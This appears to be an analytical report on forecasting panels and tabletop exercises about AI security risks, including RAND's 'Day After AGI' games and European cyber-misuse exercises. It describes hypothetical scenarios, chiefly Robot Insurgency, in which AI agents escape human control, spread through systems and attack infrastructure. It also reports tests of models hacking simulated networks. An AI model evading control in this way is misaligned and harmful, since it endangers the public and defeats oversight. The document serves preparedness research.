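Only scattered cases had appeared by early 2023, when the report's five-year window closed. In 2019 fraudsters apparently used a cloned voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy company, and in March 2022 somebody circulated a clumsy fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender. The larger changes came later. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The report's forecasts about digital attacks have held up well, though they were a few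 years early. Its scenario of a cleaning robot used to assassinate a minister is not known to have happened.

Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be scored numerically. Their prediction that existing attacks would become more common was easy to make in 2018, because online fraud was already growing. Their prediction that machines would tailor attacks to individual victims, which used to take a skilled person's time, was more informative and proved correct. It followed from the economics and didn't require guessing which group would attack whom.

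University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and crime in 2019. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes how 31 people from universities, companies and the public sector rated twenty possible crimes over the next fifteen years. They judged each by the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how easy it would be to carry out and how hard it would be to stop.

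| Crime | Level of concern in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with fake audio or video | High | Common; in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a fake video meeting |
| Tailored phishing | High | Common |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No well-known case outside war |
| Cyberattacks that use machine learning | Medium | AI agents now carry out much of an intrusion themselves |
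| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Common |
| Small robots that help burglars | Low | No sign of a trend |

The workshop was right to put impersonation in the top group. But fake videos were already in the news in 2019, and the organisers had drawn their list of crimes partly from news reports, so participants may have given high ratings to whatever was getting attention at the time. They ranked fake reviews low because they expected them to do little harm. That could hold however common fake reviews became, so their spread doesn't make the ranking wrong. The fifteen-year forecast period runs until the mid-2030s, so driverless vehicles may yet justify their ranking.

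None of the list's twenty headings was about fake sexual images of real people or of children, which have since become a problem for schools and police in many countries. "Impersonation" or "blackmail" could cover some of these cases if read broadly, but a planner who had used the list to assign detectives would probably have missed them.

### Newer panels on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For three years it will regularly ask computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. Asking the same people repeatedly shows whether they learn from events, which a one-off workshop can't. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first time the panel repeated a question, which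 panellists had originally answered in 2025.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040 and, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, a 20% chance of doing so by 2030.

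The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed one result. The institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each of several descriptions of AI progress, but it presented their answers as probabilities. These can differ, because someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after a reader noticed the error.

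The institute's study of biological risk produced a result within months. Unlike the 2015 Delphi on biological attack, it tied the risk to a measurable capability. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts expected safeguards on models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA to bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

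Most of the experts, surveyed between December 2024 and February 2025, did not expect a model to pass that test before 2030. The institute's study, published in July 2025, reported that OpenAI's o3, released that April, had apparently already passed it. By the experts' own reasoning, this result should have raised their estimate of the danger fivefold.

Ten years without such an epidemic would be little help in judging whether the 1.5% estimate is accurate. The chance of ten such years would be 86% if the true risk were 1.5% a year, and 97% if it were 0.3%.

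An experiment can test whether a model that does well on a written test also helps beginners in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

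That is nine people altogether, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% roughly four times in five. Participants with models also did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of danger, but it provides little evidence about people with some training or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

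### AI systems as forecasters

AI models now also compete with the panels at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores models' forecasts and compares them with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

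Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
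| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best people are still ahead, since four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but the gap was much larger a year earlier. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, well below the ten best, presumably because many of the extra bots were worse.

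Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system that follows market prices will move whenever the market does, whereas superforecasters can ignore a burst of excitement. This is a fair criticism of any forecaster that copies a market. The company also says Metaculus's professional forecasters lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but is no longer true.

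These contests use new questions, which avoids the problem with back-tests, where a model forecasts past events and may have picked up the answers during training or from a search. For a security workshop, the practical gain is being able to get forecasts on many more questions. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organiser could now put every question from a workshop to an AI forecaster the same afternoon and compare its answers with the experts' first ones.

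Alexander also points out that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions. Policy workshops routinely ask conditional questions, such as how much a government ban on a technology would reduce the chance of an attack. These forecasts are hard to score because we can only observe what happens with the ban or without it, not both. Forecasts of rare disasters over twenty years are even harder to score. AI forecasters face the same shortage of resolved cases as human forecasters, and models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots.

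## AI crisis exercises and what can be inferred from them

Players in a crisis exercise assume that a danger from AI has already arrived and decide how to respond, whereas forecasting panels estimate how likely the danger is. RAND has revived its "Day After" format from the 1990s for a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition.

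### Two hours in a "Day After AGI" session

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025, using the same scenario with different players. A session takes two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who don't have to prepare. In these four, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting. Players spoke for the department they represented but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held the post.

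In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack against self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, and other countries are reporting similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, go through the options their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.

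The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown. The players reconsider their advice and, in some sessions, also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

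A note-taker records the discussion. Analysts later compare the notes from all the sessions and list the questions that the arguments depended on, along with the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. Note-takers also record needs that the discussion only implied, so the lists partly reflect the analysts' interpretation.

In all four sessions, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to stop it from exploiting the chaos around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The government could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so players wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also identified steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible,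 such as protecting infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

Once they knew about the rogue agents, players in every session wanted backup systems for essential services and a way to counterattack, though they were unsure what would work. Players in one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone networks needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

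### RAND's other scenarios

According to Girven, a researcher on the RAND team, the series had reached 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours by autumn 2025, or about 13 players a session. The team had nine scenarios, including Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI could be so large and are so hard to foresee. They want officials to have capabilities and plans ready before those crises happen. They present their results as an initial view and their list of capabilities as incomplete. They say they emphasised loss of control over AI because the harm could be very large, although it is unclear how it would come about. Choosing a premise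 for its severity is sensible when the aim is to prepare. But RAND's page for the series describes the games as a way to "anticipate risks", and a busy official could easily take that as a claim about what will happen.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of an exercise in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has already done so and asks for government support. Players wanted to know whether either claim was true and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who put safety first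 were willing to trade some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

The largest of these published sets has ten sessions and 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes its scenario, in which somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated, causing a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological dangers or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

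### European officials and American lawmakers

In 2026 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session in each country, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The ministers had some influence over FlowGPT's developer but none over this one.

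The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer was awkward because the state had funded it.

| Exercise | Size | Premise | What players wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 sessions, 50 players | AI agents that nobody controls attack infrastructure | Fast tracing of attacks, sturdier infrastructure, a response plan |
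| Two Moonshots | 6 sessions | China and an American company race to AGI | Ways to check technical claims and work with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 sessions, 119 players | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Disease surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | 3 sessions, 15 to 20 players each | Criminals misuse AI models for cyberattacks | Agreed crisis thresholds, independent testing of AI models |

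Defense One (2026) reports that American lawmakers played a July game about a crisis over Taiwan, in which attackers used AI to interfere with military logistics and spread misinformation. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or worsen the crisis. The organisers sent reporters out of the room so that lawmakers could speak freely. This probably improved the discussion, but it means outsiders can't check what anyone decided.

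CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise, held on 21 July with members of two House committees, in which an AI agent played China. CSIS, a Washington research institute, had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An American volunteer playing China would probably know much less about these operations. But an agent trained on past operations may be least reliable on new kinds of attack, and in other games language models have often made different choices from human players.

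### Canada's scenario day

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa for a day. They discussed five versions of 2030 that Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out in *AI National Security Scenarios*. In one, AI hardly improves. In another, it is very capable but still short of AGI. In the other three, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) is controlled by several parties, one party, or nobody.

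The organisers built the five scenarios from three uncertainties, which were how fast AI progresses (five options), whether people can control the systems (two), and whether the frontier has many developers, two or only one (three). Of the 30 possible combinations, they mostly selected extreme ones, which they considered harder and more neglected. They included controllable superintelligence, although they thought it highly unlikely by 2030, because some companies are counting on it. Three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence because the organisers chose to include it, so the proportion doesn't indicate how likely superintelligence is.

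Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside how likely a scenario is and consider what would follow if it occurred. Yet they recommend immediate action on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility", which is a judgement about likelihood. The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Participants received a background paper describing that range beforehand, so their agreement adds little to what the organisers already thought.

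Leaving out probabilities also made it hard to set priorities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into steps that help in most futures and "necessary bets" that matter in only one future, then suggest that governments may have to start on both as soon as possible. The bets include an enforceable international halt to superintelligence, emergency stockpiles and citizen defence brigades. They consider the costs modest beside the stakes, and argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan. The argument is sound if the chance is 5%, but they offer that figure only as an illustration. A ministry with a limited budget would need probability estimates to decide which bets to fund first.

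In the scenario that stops short of AGI, agents in 2030 finish software tasks that would take an expert hours or days. Agents were already doing this in late 2026.

### Intelligence Rising and the "AI 2027" game

Players in RAND's sessions are all on the same side, whereas Intelligence Rising has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, partly by rolling dice.

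*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies usually raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Teams stole each other's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. Alliances formed along national lines, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

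The project can't support the claim in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, an Axios news report, that it "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. Three people who helped design the game also ran it, decided what each action achieved, and supplied the conclusions from their own recollections. They had filled in a standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games and written a client report for about a quarter. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and in at least ten of the 43, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all this, admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and ask other teams to build their own games for comparison.

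*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, describes a game run by the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In each 30-minute round, which represented a few months, Adler began by rolling dice and played the AI as it became more capable. Adler notes that a superintelligence would make better plans than a human player can. The game can therefore show how people respond to an AI with roughly human cunning, but no player can realistically simulate a superintelligence, which is the hardest part of the scenario.

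### What can be inferred from each part

RAND wrote the rogue agents into Robot Insurgency in advance, so their appearance in all four sessions is not evidence that such agents are likely. The same applies to China's crash programme and to FlowGPT. Intelligence Rising is a partial exception because its wars and thefts result from players' choices. But the designers wrote the rules that make racing attractive, and the facilitator decides whether an attack succeeds, so the frequency of wars partly reflects the assumptions of the designers and facilitator.

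Players' choices are only weak evidence of what real officials would do. All four Robot Insurgency groups considered cooperation with China vital once they knew about the rogue agents. But with so few sessions, a reaction that appeared in none of them could still occur in up to 53% of sessions. The players also had similar backgrounds. Of the 50, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and 15 of those were junior. RAND chose its players largely for their knowledge of AI policy or interest in it. However, one group consisted entirely of current and former government officials, and it also wanted to work with China, so the result doesn't only reflect the views of think-tank analysts.

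Robot Insurgency also had no Chinese team, whereas role-play forecasts did well in Green's experiments when people acted out both sides of a dispute. The sessions may be a fair guide to what Washington would ask for, but they provide no evidence about whether Beijing would agree.

Two Moonshots shows how much an exercise's result depends on who takes part. Suppose that 80% of people who expect a lasting advantage from AGI recommend a race, and 30% of everyone else do. In a group of twelve with ten believers, about nine would recommend racing. With two believers, about five would. Either result would mostly reflect who attended, so it would be misleading to report it as what policymakers would do. The link between belief and advice is more useful, because analysts could ask which view the real officials hold and then predict what they are likely to recommend.

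Gaps in preparedness are the easiest findings to check because they concern present conditions. Shamir and colleagues report that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were to attacks using AI. A parliamentary committee could confirm this by writing to the agencies. It is harder to establish whether a gap matters or whether the proposed remedy would work. The Robot Insurgency players thought that tracing attacks quickly would let them choose the right response, but they had no chance to try it. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players that ability in a later version, which would at least show whether it changes what they do.

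Players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European sessions all wanted governments to be able to examine AI models for themselves and to have working arrangements with the companies that build them. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be, because RAND ran all three using the same format.

### Comparing the premises with the attacks of 2026

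Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no publicly known event in that period resembled it. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people estimated the chance of a milder event, an AI-enabled attack by a state that would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country for at least two hours before 1 July 2026. Their final estimate was 4%, and no attack met the conditions. That estimate is weak evidence of forecasting skill because little time was left when they made it. The crowd's estimate from December 2025, when the question opened, would be a better test.

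In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. People were behind the attacks, and they combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

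The European exercises came much closer to this than Robot Insurgency did. In them, criminals misused a commercial model and then turned to an open one, and no AI acted on its own. The organisers deserve only modest credit, because they were writing only months ahead and Anthropic had already disclosed a state-sponsored group's use of its coding agent in November 2025. They also drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks, and staying close to the evidence made their story less dramatic but more accurate.

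The history of cyber operations also made a catastrophe like the one in Robot Insurgency seem unlikely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) explains why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' expectations. Sulmeyer expects AI to change the conditions that have limited these operations, some more than others.

The hacking capability the rogue agents would need has arrived quickly, however. In an earlier RAND study, participants with AI help did not do significantly better at hacking tasks than those without it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive cyber skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had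 broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, the developers' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

The Robot Insurgency premise requires agents that can break into well-protected systems, escape human control, spread faster than anyone can remove them, and cause deaths through physical machinery. The test results bear only on the first condition, which they have made much more plausible since RAND ran the sessions. The tests measure what a model does when told to attack, so they can't show how likely a model is to start an attack by itself. A ministry that assesses each condition separately can update its estimates as evidence arrives, instead of repeatedly judging the scenario as a whole.

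### Experience that institutions lack

The best argument for AI exercises is that no government has been through a major AI crisis. Officials learn how to handle floods and bank failures from earlier ones, but a cabinet facing a real FlowGPT would have no precedent to consult. The European officials found in a single session that they had no threshold for declaring a crisis, and it is much better to discover that in an exercise than in a real crisis. A two-hour format with no preparation also allows senior people to take part who would not give up two weeks, as RAND's Cold War players did. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends further wargames, along with stronger infrastructure and more AI expertise in government.

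A vivid story may make its premise seem more likely, as scenario exercises did with Tetlock's experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed "big changes in players' beliefs", but they relied on impressions formed during and just after games, without a survey. The facilitators' own concern about a race, and especially about a war over AI, also grew significantly as they ran games they had helped to design.

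Players representing the Chinese government tended to give high priority to AI safety, and over the years the facilitators grew more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. Most of their players were from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that players may portray a country confidently but inaccurately. A Cambridge student's guess about what a Chinese leader would do is very weak evidence about Chinese policy, even if a facilitator sees it played many times.

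But some of the facilitators' concern may have come from the news, since ChatGPT appeared during the same period. Taking a vivid story more seriously can also make people more accurate. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider the possibility. The game's pace proved more realistic than their original estimates. Most forecasters in those years underestimated AI, so players who left expecting faster progress had probably become more accurate.

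An exercise that anticipated the pace of AI progress may still be wrong about the rest of its scenario. Later events provided evidence about the pace of progress, but no comparable evidence exists on whether the loser of an AI race would start a war. Players who leave more worried about war therefore can't tell whether their new estimate is more accurate or exaggerated. Organisers can keep the benefit of rehearsal and still find out how much it distorts people's estimates, but they have to plan for that before the exercise begins.

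### Rules for designing better exercises

Organisers should ask each player privately, before the briefing and again at the end, to estimate the chances of the premise and of some alternative events that the scenario does not mention, all by a fixed date. If some of the events cover every possibility, their probabilities should add up to 100%, and any other total would expose the error Tetlock found. Other invitees, chosen at random, could spend the two hours reading a factual briefing instead of playing, and answer the same questions. If estimates rose only among the players, the scenario would be the likely cause.

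This would not take an enormous study. Suppose individual estimates typically shift by 15 percentage points up or down. The average shift among 119 players, the number in Viral Uplift, would then have a standard error of 15/√119, or about 1.4 points, so an average rise of three points would be noticeable. In practice the study would need more people, because players in the same room influence one another. Players whose estimates rose should also say which fact changed their minds, such as a water company having no manual controls, because spending two hours picturing a disaster is not a reason to raise an estimate.

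Scenarios should come from several authors who disagree. Separate divisions at RAND built its two Cold War Games, and the games had opposite endings. Today an organiser could ask a team worried about loss of control, a team that considers it far-fetched and a team of criminal investigators to each write a scenario for the same year. Anything the players need in all three scenarios is a safer investment than something they need in only one. Differences between the scenarios would also give the sponsor a rough idea of how much a scenario depends on its author.

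When organisers repeat a scenario, they should change one feature at a time and assign groups to the versions at random. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions to sharpen the discussion. This is reasonable while developing an exercise, but because the players also differed, nobody can tell whether the changes or the players caused the differences between sessions. Their idea of adding a rapid way to trace attacks could be tested in a randomised experiment. Another version could add a live Chinese team to test whether American players still recommend cooperation when the other side can refuse.

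Such experiments need many sessions. If half the groups without the new ability chose a cooperative response, and 80% of the groups with it did, an experiment would need about 39 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 78 sessions, or roughly 2,100 player hours. RAND says it has now run hundreds of simulations, so it could run such an experiment if it concentrated on one or two scenarios instead of spreading its players over nine or more.

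Every exercise should also produce dated predictions. For Robot Insurgency, one could be that "by 31 December 2028, a G7 government will publicly conclude that an AI system acting without human direction cut off power or water to at least 10,000 people for two hours". An event this extreme will probably not occur, and its absence would reveal little about the forecasters' skill. Organisers therefore need to add questions that resolve soon. These should cover the scenario's separate conditions, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by next summer. Organisers could also ask whether the government will have adopted a crisis threshold within a year, which would show whether officials acted on the exercise.

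Finally, someone other than the organisers should score the predictions and publish the results, even when the predictions were wrong. Organisers should decide in advance which forecast counts, because forecasting is much easier days before the deadline than at the start. They can publish the distribution of players' probabilities without names, so lawmakers and officials can still speak freely. The scoring also needs an institution that will last until the forecasts can be checked, which for an exercise about 2030 means 2031. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, and its archive remains online but accepts no new forecasts.
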